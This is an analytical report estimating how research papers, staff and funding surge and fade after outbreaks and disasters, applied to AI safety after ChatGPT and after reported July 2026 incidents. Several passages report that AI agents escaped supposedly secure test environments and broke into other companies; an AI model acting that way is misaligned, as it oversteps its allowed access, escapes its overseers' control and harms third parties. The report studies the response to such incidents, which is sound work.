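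The peak ratio for Ebola funding depends on the baseline. Fitchett, Lichtman and colleagues (2016), in *Ebola research funding*, counted $1.035 billion for Ebola and Marburg virus between 1997 and April 2015. Funders awarded 42% of it in 2014 and 2015. The rest averages about $35 million a year, so the 2015 peak was 17 times the baseline. Infection Control Today's *New funding Ebola hides ongoing decline, report finds* puts earlier spending at only a little over $10 million a year, which gives a ratio above 50. I would treat 17 as a minimum because that baseline includes Marburg. Including related fevers in the peak as well changes the ratio little, since the 2015 total is then $631 million, according to KFF's *2015 Influx Of Ebola Money Masks Declines In R&D Funding*.

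US spending on global health security, which pays for work abroad to detect and stop outbreaks, was usually $400–500 million a year before COVID-19. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security* puts it at $1.34 billion in FY2015, after Ebola, and $1.67 billion in FY2021. The increase after Ebola was gone before the pandemic, but most of the later one remained in FY2023, when spending was $1.49 billion.

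Health aid to poorer countries peaked at $84 billion during the pandemic and fell to $64 billion in 2023, still a third above its 2019 level, according to Healthcare Digital's *Global Health Funding 'Facing Post-Pandemic Challenges'*. VOV World's *Global health aid sinks to 15-year low* (2025) reports a later estimate of $80 billion at the peak and $39 billion in 2025, which is below the 2019 level of about $48 billion.

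### Medians, and how far one event moves them

The medians below use the midpoint of any range and exclude climate giving. For the last column, I left out all the series from one event at a time.

| Measure | Series | Median | Range | Median with one event removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to peak, papers (years) | 5 | 1.5 | 1–2 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Time to peak, money (years) | 12 | 1 | 0–23 | 1–2 |
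| Time to peak, staff (years) | 3 | 3 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| Peak ratio, money | 7 | 3.7 | 1.7–40 | 3.3–9 |
| Peak ratio, staff | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Half-life, papers (years) | 3 | 3.8 | 1.7–5.5 | 2.7–4.6 |
| Half-life, money (years) | 11 | 9.5 | 0.8–34 | 6–11 |

The median half-life for money falls to about six years without the 2001 attacks and rises to about eleven without COVID-19, Ebola or mpox. The median peak ratio is less stable. Removing COVID-19 raises it from 3.7 to 9, because the two COVID-19 series with a known baseline both started with large budgets.

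The size of the starting budget seems to explain much of the variation in peak ratios. Zika research rose 40-fold from $6 million a year, and Ebola research rose at least 17-fold from about $35 million. US global health security rose three- or fourfold from about $450 million, while health aid less than doubled from about $48 billion. Biodefence is an exception, with a ninefold rise from about $600 million. In dollars the order is almost reversed, with an extra $237 million for Zika and $36 billion for aid. Smaller budgets have higher ratios partly because any given increase is a larger multiple of a small budget.

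Funding totals for a broad field can completely hide a surge in research on one hazard. *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* covers public and charitable awards for infectious disease research from 2000 to 2017, a period that includes SARS, H1N1, Ebola and Zika. The yearly total ranged from $4.1 billion to $8.4 billion, so the highest was only about twice the lowest. Ebola and Zika together received 1.4% of the funding. A base rate for a new hazard should therefore come from fields that, when their event happened, were about as large and as narrowly defined as the new hazard's field.

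Funding had a median half-life of about 12 years for hazards that eased or did not recur, and about 4 years for those that continued. Papers on SARS, which disappeared, also declined more slowly than those on COVID-19. I doubt that a hazard's disappearance helps its funding. The difference in funding probably arose because the recent outbreaks drew on emergency money and the older American programmes on regular budgets.

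### Do papers move first, then budgets, then staff?

Money for outbreaks since 2014 has a median half-life of about four years, almost the same as papers. Across all the series, median half-lives appear shortest for papers, longer for budgets and longest for staff. The gap between papers and budgets may reflect the cases measured, since all the paper series come from outbreaks since 2003, while most of the long half-lives for money come from American programmes that began in the 1970s, 1980s and 2001.

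A fairer test compares papers and money after the same event. Three events allow it:

| Event | Money peaked | Papers peaked | Half-life, money (years) | Half-life, papers (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2014 | 2015 | 2015 or 2016 | 4 | 3–4.5 |
| Zika, 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | – | – |
| COVID-19, 2020 (vaccine grants) | 2020 | 2021 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Funding peaked before papers for Zika and COVID-19, and either before them or in the same year for Ebola. It also faded at least as fast as papers in the two cases with half-lives. This fits the delay between a grant and the papers it funds. Papers may still start to rise first, but I don't think they peak and fade before funding in recent outbreaks.

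Papers by company researchers arrive later still. Beall, Moradpour and Hollis (2021), in *The private versus public contribution to the biomedical literature*, found that the share of Ebola papers with an industry author was 4.0% after 14 months and about 7.5% after seven years. The total number of papers can therefore be falling while companies are still finishing their work.

Staffing seems to peak last, with a median time to peak of three years. Its slow decay is harder to interpret. Total NRC staff numbers were falling at a rate that would halve them in about 130 years, mostly because the surge had added only a fifth to a large agency. The extra staff alone had a half-life of about 14 years at the NRC, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 years at the SEC, where the decline was as fast as that of COVID-19 papers. Research money at the NRC halved about every seven years, so it fell faster than the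 extra staff, as expected.

There are no data on staffing over time for any of the outbreaks, and none on papers over time for reactor accidents or accounting fraud, so no one has tested the full order in which papers, budgets and staff increase for any one hazard. Staff numbers at a public health agency before and after the 2014 Ebola epidemic would be a good place to start.

### Emergencies that drew no surge

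Every event in the large table was followed by a rise, so the medians describe only successful surges. The WHO's declarations of international emergencies are a fairer sample, because nobody chose them with the later response in mind. There have been nine since 2009:

| Disease and date | Clear rise? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, April 2009 | Yes | Papers |
| Polio, May 2014 | Unknown | No count |
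| Ebola, August 2014 | Yes | Papers, research money, US global health security |
| Zika, February 2016 | Yes | Papers, research money |
| Ebola, July 2019 | No | Papers |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Yes | Papers, vaccine grants, US global health security, aid |
| Mpox, July 2022 | Yes | Vaccine grants |
| Mpox, August 2024 | No | Vaccine grants |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), May 2026 | Too early | – |

Five of the seven emergencies with outcome data (71%) led to a clear rise. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is wide, from about 36% to 92%. The evidence is also uneven, because I have data on papers but not funding for some emergencies, and on vaccine grants but not papers for mpox.

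Like Zhang and colleagues, Beall and colleagues left out polio, in their case because vaccines already existed. Both decisions were reasonable for their purposes, but they exclude the emergency that was probably least likely to attract new research. If research did not rise after the polio emergency, it rose after five of the eight emergencies.

Both failures were a disease's second emergency, and all five successes were first emergencies. If the failures had fallen at random among the seven emergencies, the chance of both being repeats would be 1 in 21. I noticed the pattern after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than that figure suggests. Researchers and funders may respond less to a familiar threat. Or the second emergency may arrive while the first surge is still fading, so that new work only slows the decline, as seems to have happened with Ebola funding in 2018.

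The Bundibugyo emergency, the third for Ebola but the first for this species, will test this. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* reports that none of the 94 products in development against Ebola and related viruses specifically targets Bundibugyo. The emergency was still in force on 24 August 2026, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). CEPI, the vaccine coalition founded after the West African epidemic, reports in *100 days into the BDBV response* (2026) that the response reached some milestones faster than the COVID-19 response did. That speed is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether total effort has risen.

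The WHO's list probably still overstates how often outbreaks lead to surges. A declaration requires a risk of spread across borders, so the list is skewed towards outbreaks that other countries have reason to fear. The Bundibugyo outbreaks of 2007 and 2012 are not on it, and neither created nearly as much demand for diagnostic tests as the West African epidemic. Counting those two as outbreaks without a surge would lower the rate to five in nine.

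Leaving out the failures inflates the expected surge. Suppose four events in six produce a threefold rise and two produce none:

mean peak ratio = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ 6 = 2.3

An analyst who looked only at the four successes would expect a ratio of 3. That implies an excess of 2 times the baseline instead of 1.3, which is about 50% too high.

For someone deciding whether to work on a hazard now, even 2.3 is too high. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, a tripling of the total work cuts the value of an extra unit to a third. With four such cases and two without a rise, the average value of an extra unit is

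(4 × 1/3 + 2 × 1) ÷ 6 = 0.56

of its value without a surge. A certain increase of 1.8 times would have the same effect. The cases without a surge count for more here because those are the ones in which early work is most valuable.

### Earlier comparisons across hazards

The earlier estimates I know of compare diseases, apart from Peters and Hogwood's count of American government organisations. They mostly agree with the medians on timing. Zhang and colleagues found a peak within two years, and this seems to hold even for tiny surges. Ebola's share of medical papers first peaked in 1978, two years after the first known outbreak, according to *Spatiotemporal analysis of tropical disease research*.

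Estimates of size vary much more. Beall and colleagues counted the papers that had appeared by 428 days after the WHO declared each of four emergencies: 278 on H1N1, 976 on Ebola, 1,147 on Zika and 105,466 on COVID-19. Zika had about four times as many papers as H1N1, so their description of the first three as extremely similar holds only on a chart scaled to include COVID-19. H1N1 later had the highest yearly peak of the three in Zhang and colleagues' data, so the first 14 months are a poor guide to how large a surge will become. However, the two searches used different databases, which could account for some of the change in order.

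COVID-19 also received about eleven times as much research and development funding per year as the WHO's nine priority pathogens combined. It received over $14 billion between 2020 and 2022, compared with $1.7 billion for the nine pathogens between 2019 and 2022, according to Devex's *The 100 Days Mission has a loooong way to go*. I have used medians because COVID-19 would dominate any mean that included it.

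Spending across all emerging diseases gives some support to the view that effort settles at a higher level. Policy Cures Research put the total at $886 million in 2018, the highest in its five years of data, although funding for both Ebola and Zika was below its peak. Part of the difference was funding for "Disease X" (an unknown future pathogen) and other research not tied to one disease, which rose from about $14 million in 2016 to more than $171 million in 2018.

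The years after COVID-19 look worse. ANRS's *100 Days Mission 5th implementation report* (2026) found that total investment in pandemic countermeasures was still falling in FY2024, and IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* found declines for most pathogens and types of product. The exception was platform technologies, which developers can adapt to many diseases. General-purpose work also grew while money for Ebola and Zika fell, so it may be the most lasting part of a surge, but two episodes are limited evidence.

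Nearly all of these figures depend on the United States, so China is a useful check. According to *Research and Development of Medical Countermeasures for Emerging Infectious Diseases, China, 1990–2022*, China's main science foundation gave $8.8 million for work on emerging infections in 2015, a third of all it gave for such work between 1990 and 2019. By 2019 its funding was back at the 2011 level. The sums are small, but the peak came one year after the Ebola declaration, as it did elsewhere, and the increase seems to have disappeared within four years of the peak.

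Better comparisons may soon be possible. *Living mapping review of global research funding for pandemic-prone infectious diseases* (Furst, Antonio and colleagues, 2026) describes a live database of 20,362 grants worth at least $14.4 billion, but its analysis starts in 2020, so it has no baseline for COVID-19.

### How much a dozen cases can support

In the table, budgets that rose after events up to 2001 have half-lives of 8 to 34 years, while those that rose after 2014 have half-lives of 0.8 to 12 years. This difference does not establish that surges now fade faster, because the recent group includes only surges that have already started to fall. Climate giving, for example, is left out because it is still growing. The source of the money also changed over the same period, and twelve events are too few to separate its effect from that of the date.

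A range asks less of the data. If a new case is drawn from the same population as n earlier, independent ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the order of size, so the chance that it falls between the lowest and the highest of them is

(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Half-lives for money range from 0.8 to 34 years across six separate events. With six events, the chance that a new case falls within the range is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%, so about three new cases in ten should fall outside it, even though it is very wide. Half-lives for papers range from 1.7 to 5.5 years across three events, and half of new cases should fall outside that range.

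Those figures are optimistic because the cases are not independent. Seven of the twelve events are diseases, and Congress or American agencies paid for much of the response to most of them. If the outcomes of any two cases had a correlation of 0.3, twelve cases would estimate an average about as precisely as three independent ones. The 0.3 is a guess, but if the true correlation is anywhere near it, the second decimal place of these medians is meaningless, and I would not put much trust in the first.

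## AI safety effort so far: staff, papers and money

Two events could have set off surges in AI safety work, which aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their makers' intentions. The first was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The second was the disclosure by OpenAI and Anthropic, from July 2026, that their AI agents had escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

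The data cover nearly three years after the first event. For the second event, they end on 1 November 2026, less than four months after the first disclosures, which is long enough to show early changes but not a surge.

### Staff

Most estimates of the field's size go back to two by Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he estimated about 600 technical and 500 other FTEs. The total grew about 40% a year over those three years, from 400 to 1,100, with technical staff growing about 26% a year and other staff about 71%.

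The curves he fitted to the 2025 data rise more slowly, by 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for other staff. This is partly because they start in 2010, and the field grew slowly until 2020. By his figures, the number of technical staff grew about 12% a year from 2010 to 2019 and about 31% a year after that.

McAleese's lists of organisations also changed. Organisations on the 2025 lists that already existed at the end of 2022 employ about 700 people, compared with 400 in his first count. Some had hired since 2022, but he had missed others the first time, so part of the 40% comes from adding them.

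He also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he used its current size for every year since it opened, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. He accepted that this makes the early figures too high. It also means the series rises only when a new organisation opens, so it misses hiring by existing ones. Growth from those 700 people to September 2025 is only 18% a year. The true rate since 2022 is probably between 18% and 40%.

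The lists also show roughly when the growth came. The table groups September 2025 staff by the year their organisation started.

| Organisation started | Technical staff | Non-technical staff | Of these, in UK, US and EU government bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 2021 | 110 | 26 | 0 |
| 2022 | 142 | 41 | 0 |
| 2023 | 136 | 88 | 85 |
| 2024 | 83 | 96 | 51 |
| 2025, to September | 24 | 11 | 0 |

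Technical groups founded in 2021 and 2022 employ more people than those founded in 2023 and 2024. Older groups have had longer to hire, and one organisation appears twice in the 2022 row, but the technical field was clearly growing before ChatGPT came out.

Non-technical work looks more like a response to public attention, since the number of staff in new organisations doubled in 2023. If non-technical staff numbers had kept growing as they did from 2020 to 2022, they would have reached about 400 by September 2025. McAleese's list has 489, about 1.2 times as many. Nearly all of the difference comes from government offices. Without them, the non-technical column would read 41, 53 and 46 for 2022 to 2024.

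Readers of the 2025 count reported both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that his group had 18 technical staff; McAleese had counted 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Several Chinese groups were missing. But a researcher at a Cambridge centre said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant questions.

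The larger omission is people outside organisations that call themselves AI safety groups, including university researchers and company engineers who work on it part of the time. McAleese's technical list has 85 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, although OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees. One reader noticed that his estimate for 2016 had more than doubled between the two counts and suggested that the true 2025 figure was probably also 50–100% higher, which would put the field at 1,650 to 2,200 people. A stricter definition gives far fewer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety.

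Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. One forecast is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships this year, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field. Far fewer will become full-time staff, but the training programmes were growing quickly before the July disclosures.

### Papers

The best series of paper counts comes from Silva (2026), *Whose Safety?*, which argues that safety research neglects harm to Black people. To test this, Silva classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A paper counted as safety research if its main concern was aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control or catastrophe.

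Subtracting Silva's counts for 2020 and for 2023 to 2025 from the total leaves 126 safety papers for 2021 and 2022 together. If the number grew by the same percentage in both years, safety's share of all papers rose by about a third each year before ChatGPT. The table extends that trend to later years.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers | Share expected from the earlier trend | Ratio |
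|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | – | – |
| 2021–22 | 126 | 0.7% | – | – |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 2.1% | 3.1 |

The 2023 figure is too close to an uncertain trend to count as a clear rise, so the first clear rise came at the 2024 conferences, between one and two years after ChatGPT's release. Part of that lag is the delay between submitting a paper and presenting it. The ratio to trend had reached about three by 2025 and was still rising. It would be 8.5 against a flat baseline of 0.7%, so the choice of baseline matters more here than for most earlier surges.

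Ethics papers are the closest comparison for safety papers, because they appear at the same conferences and ChatGPT drew attention to both subjects. Their share stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and the share of safety papers passed it in 2025. The growth in safety papers therefore wasn't just part of a general rise in concern about AI.

Some of the rise is probably relabelling that results from Silva's definition of safety, which includes attacks on large language models but puts attacks on narrower systems, such as image classifiers, under reliability. When researchers who study attacks moved to language models along with the rest of the field, similar work began to count as safety. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from about 6 papers in 2020 (18% of safety papers) to about 770 in 2025 (60%). They account for about three-fifths of the total growth,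 though much of the work in them is certainly new.

Work aimed most directly at preventing catastrophe is still rare. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about deceptive models, dangerous-capability tests, biological risk or controlling untrusted models.

Silva used one language model to sort the papers by title and abstract, and checked samples with a second. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety in 98% of cases, and on whether the concern was central to the paper, which decides the final count, in 85%. A human reader agreed with the first model in 29 of the 34 cases where the models differed.

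The definition of a safety paper affects the level of the series more than these errors do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, counted 2,874 papers as purely safety and 2,959 as purely ethics, using a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers they had classed as safety and put only 27% in the same class, moving most of the rest to reliability or general machine learning.

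*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of the field's history with data to June 2026, includes yearly counts of papers on arXiv, the main preprint server. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts do, doubled from 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021, then rose to 657 in 2025. That later growth, about 76% a year, was very fast but no faster than before ChatGPT.

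The number of papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then the method was a standard way to build commercial chatbots, so counting all of those papers as safety work would exaggerate the surge in safety research.

### Government institutes

Governments announced funding sooner than conferences published papers. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and the EU's AI Office, which enforces much of the bloc's AI law, was set up in 2024.

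McAleese estimated in 2025 that 75 people worked on AI safety at the British institute, 50 at the EU office and 10 at the American institute. These estimates predate the 2026 incidents. The British institute took about two and a half years from the announcement to reach that size. In 2025 both national institutes dropped "safety" from their names, the British one becoming the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

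*A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts money connected with the British institute at $159 million, and lists $74 million from ARIA (a British research funding agency), $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. These five sums make up 40% of the $764 million in grants that the database itemises. According to the paper, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

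That seems doubtful, because the database misses so much philanthropic money. It lists about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than the largest philanthropic funder gave in 2025 alone. The missing money also makes funding appear to have risen only slightly, from $121 million a year in 2022–23 to $134 million a year since.

### Philanthropic and company money

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its yearly giving to technical safety reached $81.7 million in 2021 and didn't rise immediately after ChatGPT's release. Its grants to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, fell from $10.7 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023.

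FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released, ending the FTX Future Fund, which had given AI safety about $32 million in half a year. New funding in 2023 first had to replace those grants, so funding totals probably understate the response in the first year.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and $351 million in 2025. The category may be wider than in 2021, so the 2025 total was at most about four times the earlier peak. The extra $183 million need not have come from Coefficient's other causes, because its total giving rose by at least $330 million that year. That figure is implied by its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, which reports a rise of over 50%, to more than $1 billion.

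The choice of starting year can make growth in money for governance (policy research and advocacy) look like a surge. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes this money as exploding after ChatGPT, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But it had already nearly tripled in 2022, from $3.6 million to $10.3 million, and ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year. The series also seems to leave out $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to start a policy centre at Georgetown University. If that grant is spread over its five years, governance money rose about 2.4-fold from 2020 to 2023, instead of twelvefold.

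Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most current totals, covering 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is a platform that hosts and makes AI safety grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | 100 |
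| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Giving would more than triple if the expectations came true. Coefficient's planned $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, including biosecurity. Its recorded 2026 grants come to about $530 million, including three large grants missing from its online database. Using that figure would lower the 2026 total to about $1.4 billion, still around two and a half times the 2025 total. The funders also give to one another, so the rows overlap.

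The 2025 column also has errors. The bulletin gives no figure for Astralis, which had deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million includes other causes, and the post *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* puts AI's share at about 86%. Coefficient supplied 72% of the total, so how it dates its grants can shift the whole series.

In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, a research organisation. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calls this Coefficient's largest AI safety grant and traces part of Resolution back to a group that started with $143,000 in 2023.

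Manifund also runs Trace, a grant database that listed $2.8 billion in AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by 1 November. Most of that rise must be older grants added after the launch, since the funders above gave far less than $700 million in those months. Anyone using Trace to chart the response to the July incidents would need to sort grants by award date, not by the date they were added.

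Company spending is the largest gap in the funding data, because AI companies pay for safety teams and computing out of general budgets and outsiders can't see how much. Venture investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, but they want a return, and some of the money pays for ordinary product work.

### How effort responded to ChatGPT

None of the main series had started to fall by its latest date, so we can't yet measure a half-life, and the ratios are only the highest so far.

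| Series | Before ChatGPT | Latest | Onset lag | Ratio to baseline so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of conference papers | 0.7% (2021–22) | 6.4% (2025) | 1–2 years | 3, or 8.5 if flat |
| Technical staff | About 400 | 620 (2025) | No rise above trend | Below 1 |
| Non-technical staff | About 290 | 489 (2025) | Under 1 year | 1.2 |
| Government institutes | None | Three bodies | 5 months to first money | No baseline |
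| Coefficient's technical safety giving | $82 million (2021) | $351 million (2025) | 1–2 years | 4 or less, if flat |

The staff rows use organisations' 2025 sizes for every year, so they leave out growth inside existing organisations and should be too low. The technical row is the weakest because its baseline includes the rapid growth of 2021 and 2022. The order differed from that of most earlier surges, as governments announced money within months, while papers and the main private funder took more than a year. Papers on an outbreak can appear within weeks, but these conferences publish on a fixed yearly schedule.

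Some smaller parts of the response have already ended or seem to be ending. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a safety fund of over $10 million in October 2023, handed out most of it in 2024 and 2025, and now seems to be winding it down. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

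The number of new organisations founded each year may have peaked in 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 for that year and 7 for 2025. Its totals imply none in the first half of 2026, which probably reflects delays in recording new organisations more than a collapse.

### After the July 2026 incidents

The largest funding increases for 2026 began before the agents' break-ins became public. Coefficient says it has been changing how it works for a year and a half, and it announced the Resolution grant in July. Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round closed in April.

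That round recommended $63 million of grants in September, above its own estimate of $14–28 million. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's usual donor, gave $34 million, about the same as the whole of 2025, and Moskovitz joined as a second donor and gave the other $29 million. The incidents may have encouraged them to give more, but the addition of a second donor is a simpler explanation for the increase.

New pledges came quickly, mostly in September and October:

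| Pledge | Amount | Period | Paid by 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $1 billion | 5 years | Not published |
| Accenture, a consultancy | At least $1 billion | 5 years | Not published |
| NVIDIA, for British research | Computing worth $250 million | 5 years | Not published |
| Jan Beckers, a German investor | €50 million | 3–7 years | Not published |
| Mercor, an AI training company | $5 million | Not stated | Not published |

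Spread evenly, these sums come to more than $450 million a year, equal to most of what the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025. Independent researchers could apply for little of that money. Tom's Guide reports the first two as sums that each company "expects to invest". Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to place evaluators inside Anthropic, so both totals could include the same money. NVIDIA is offering computing, not cash. Only Beckers and Mercor have opened grant programmes, and Mercor's takes applicants only from the United States and Britain.

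By late September the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had paid out nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the $815 million in commitments it had announced across all its programmes. Since June it had been finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which includes AI's effects on young people, but by November it still had not named the recipients.

A smaller case is Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google researchers founded to put human reviewers alongside AI ones. It had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*.

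The amount of money that clearly moved after July is much smaller. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes fast grants to individuals, had awarded about $9.1 million in 2026 by 1 November, an average of $0.9 million a month. In the last 17 days it awarded $1.2 million, more than twice that average rate. Some of the increase came from a grant programme it took over from Coefficient, and so short a period may not be representative.

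Lightcone Commons, a fund that opened in July, first expected to distribute $15–25 million and now expects to distribute about $45 million. By 1 November it had not published a list of grants, though one recipient had announced a grant of $275,000.

Expected funding can change as easily because of a new estimation method as because of donors' decisions. In August the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated Longview's giving for 2026 at about $354 million by doubling its first-half increase. The November edition instead uses $200 million, a target from Longview's own hiring page. The difference of about $154 million is larger than all the money known to have moved since July.

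Hiring by funders has barely changed. Longview's staff list grew from 34 to 37 and Macroscopic's from 16 to 17, and neither has any open roles. Coefficient had no open roles on 15 October. Yet in May *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a post by one of its staff, said that tens of billions of dollars were waiting on a tiny number of people able to vet projects. The 13 funders in the bulletin have about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety. At the total expected for 2026, that would be about $13 million per person.

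BlueDot is the exception. It grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year, but that six-month period began before July.

Coefficient is also trying to create organisations that could spend the money. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start new AI safety groups. Any staff these groups hire will appear in a headcount in 2027 at the earliest.

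The main official response in the United States came with no new budget. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, six AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, voluntarily committing to internal controls, a team to run them, outside assessment and a board committee. The companies will need people to do this work, and most will probably be employees or contractors, whom McAleese's counts largely leave out.

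## What the base rates imply for AI safety

How much a person adds by working on AI safety today depends partly on how many others join later. Some people expect so many to join that much of today's work would get done anyway. Others expect newcomers to arrive too late or to leave after a while. A few think AI differs so much from earlier hazards that past surges are no guide.

### Whether later entrants will do the work anyway

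In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord made the best-known case for postponing some of the work. He argued that people see distant risks poorly, which he called nearsightedness, so someone who starts decades early may pick the wrong risk or the wrong way to address it. He made exceptions for work that sets a field's direction, builds lasting skills or brings in more people. He thought an hour of recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of later work.

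Readers of the essay disagreed about whether starting early has any advantage. One imagined that AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years and that most safety research would happen after year 20, so anyone working now would supply a larger share of the effort if AI came in 10 years. Another replied that early researchers take the easiest problems and leave the harder ones to others, which cancels the advantage. The reply holds if everyone finishes before AI arrives, because in Cotton-Barratt's formula the value of extra work depends on the total amount of work, regardless of who went first. It fails if AI arrives before the later researchers start, since, as Cotton-Barratt noted, only people working now can reduce the early risks, while many people will be able to work on the later ones.

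The economist Robin Hanson wanted to wait longer than Ord did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people can save their resources until later, when they will know more about the problem. He thought building a field long before it is needed made as little sense as asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. Ord also recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, AI governance was a new idea and Dafoe was trying to found the field. It now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes about ten years to build and the need comes in about twelve, Hanson's rule favours building it now.

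Ord now thinks AI safety is probably more neglected today than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work done now. He says this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late. He puts the chance that such AI arrives within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

### An inflow that comes late or fades

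Many pessimists see COVID-19 as a preview of how governments would respond to an AI accident. Some virologists do "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a virus more dangerous, and few people have a financial stake in that work. They argue that if governments would not restrict it even after a pandemic, they are unlikely to restrict one of the world's richest industries after an AI accident.

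The United States, at least, did eventually impose restrictions. Wain-Hobson wrote in *Caring, the problem within* that the problem took 13 years to solve and that progress came from an unexpected source, an executive order by President Trump. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed.

This is good evidence that governments can be slow to restrain risky work even after a disaster. It is weaker evidence that they will be slow to fund research. Large coronavirus vaccine grants came in the first year of the same pandemic, and the British government promised money for work on advanced AI within months of ChatGPT's release, probably because spending money offends fewer people than banning research. The evidence therefore supports a forecast of delay more strongly for AI regulation than for AI safety funding.

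The forecast that help will fade has more support. Coronavirus vaccine grants collapsed within a few years, and the two WHO emergencies that drew no clear rise in effort were each the second declared for the same disease. If repeat events also draw less effort in AI, the agent break-ins of July 2026 should bring a weaker response than ChatGPT's release did. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT's release was not an accident.

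Hanson expected a weak response partly because he worried that early alarm would teach the public to dismiss later warnings. Ord similarly worries that if a forecast for the near future names a year and that year passes uneventfully, people may dismiss the whole subject. Either effect would lower the peak ratio after a future incident.

### Whether AI has a precedent

The objection that AI has no close precedent applies most strongly to comparisons with disease outbreaks. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* notes that countries already have mandatory rules for reporting and tracking disease, known bodies that receive the reports, and standards for handling pathogens. No international law prohibits risky AI development, and the risk is probably growing much faster than the response to it.

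A government-funded surge in AI safety work is likely to start more slowly than one for a virus. After an outbreak, Congress can send money to the NIH, which already has reviewers and thousands of laboratories to fund. The three main government bodies for AI safety had about 135 staff between them in 2025, too few to spend a comparable sum quickly.

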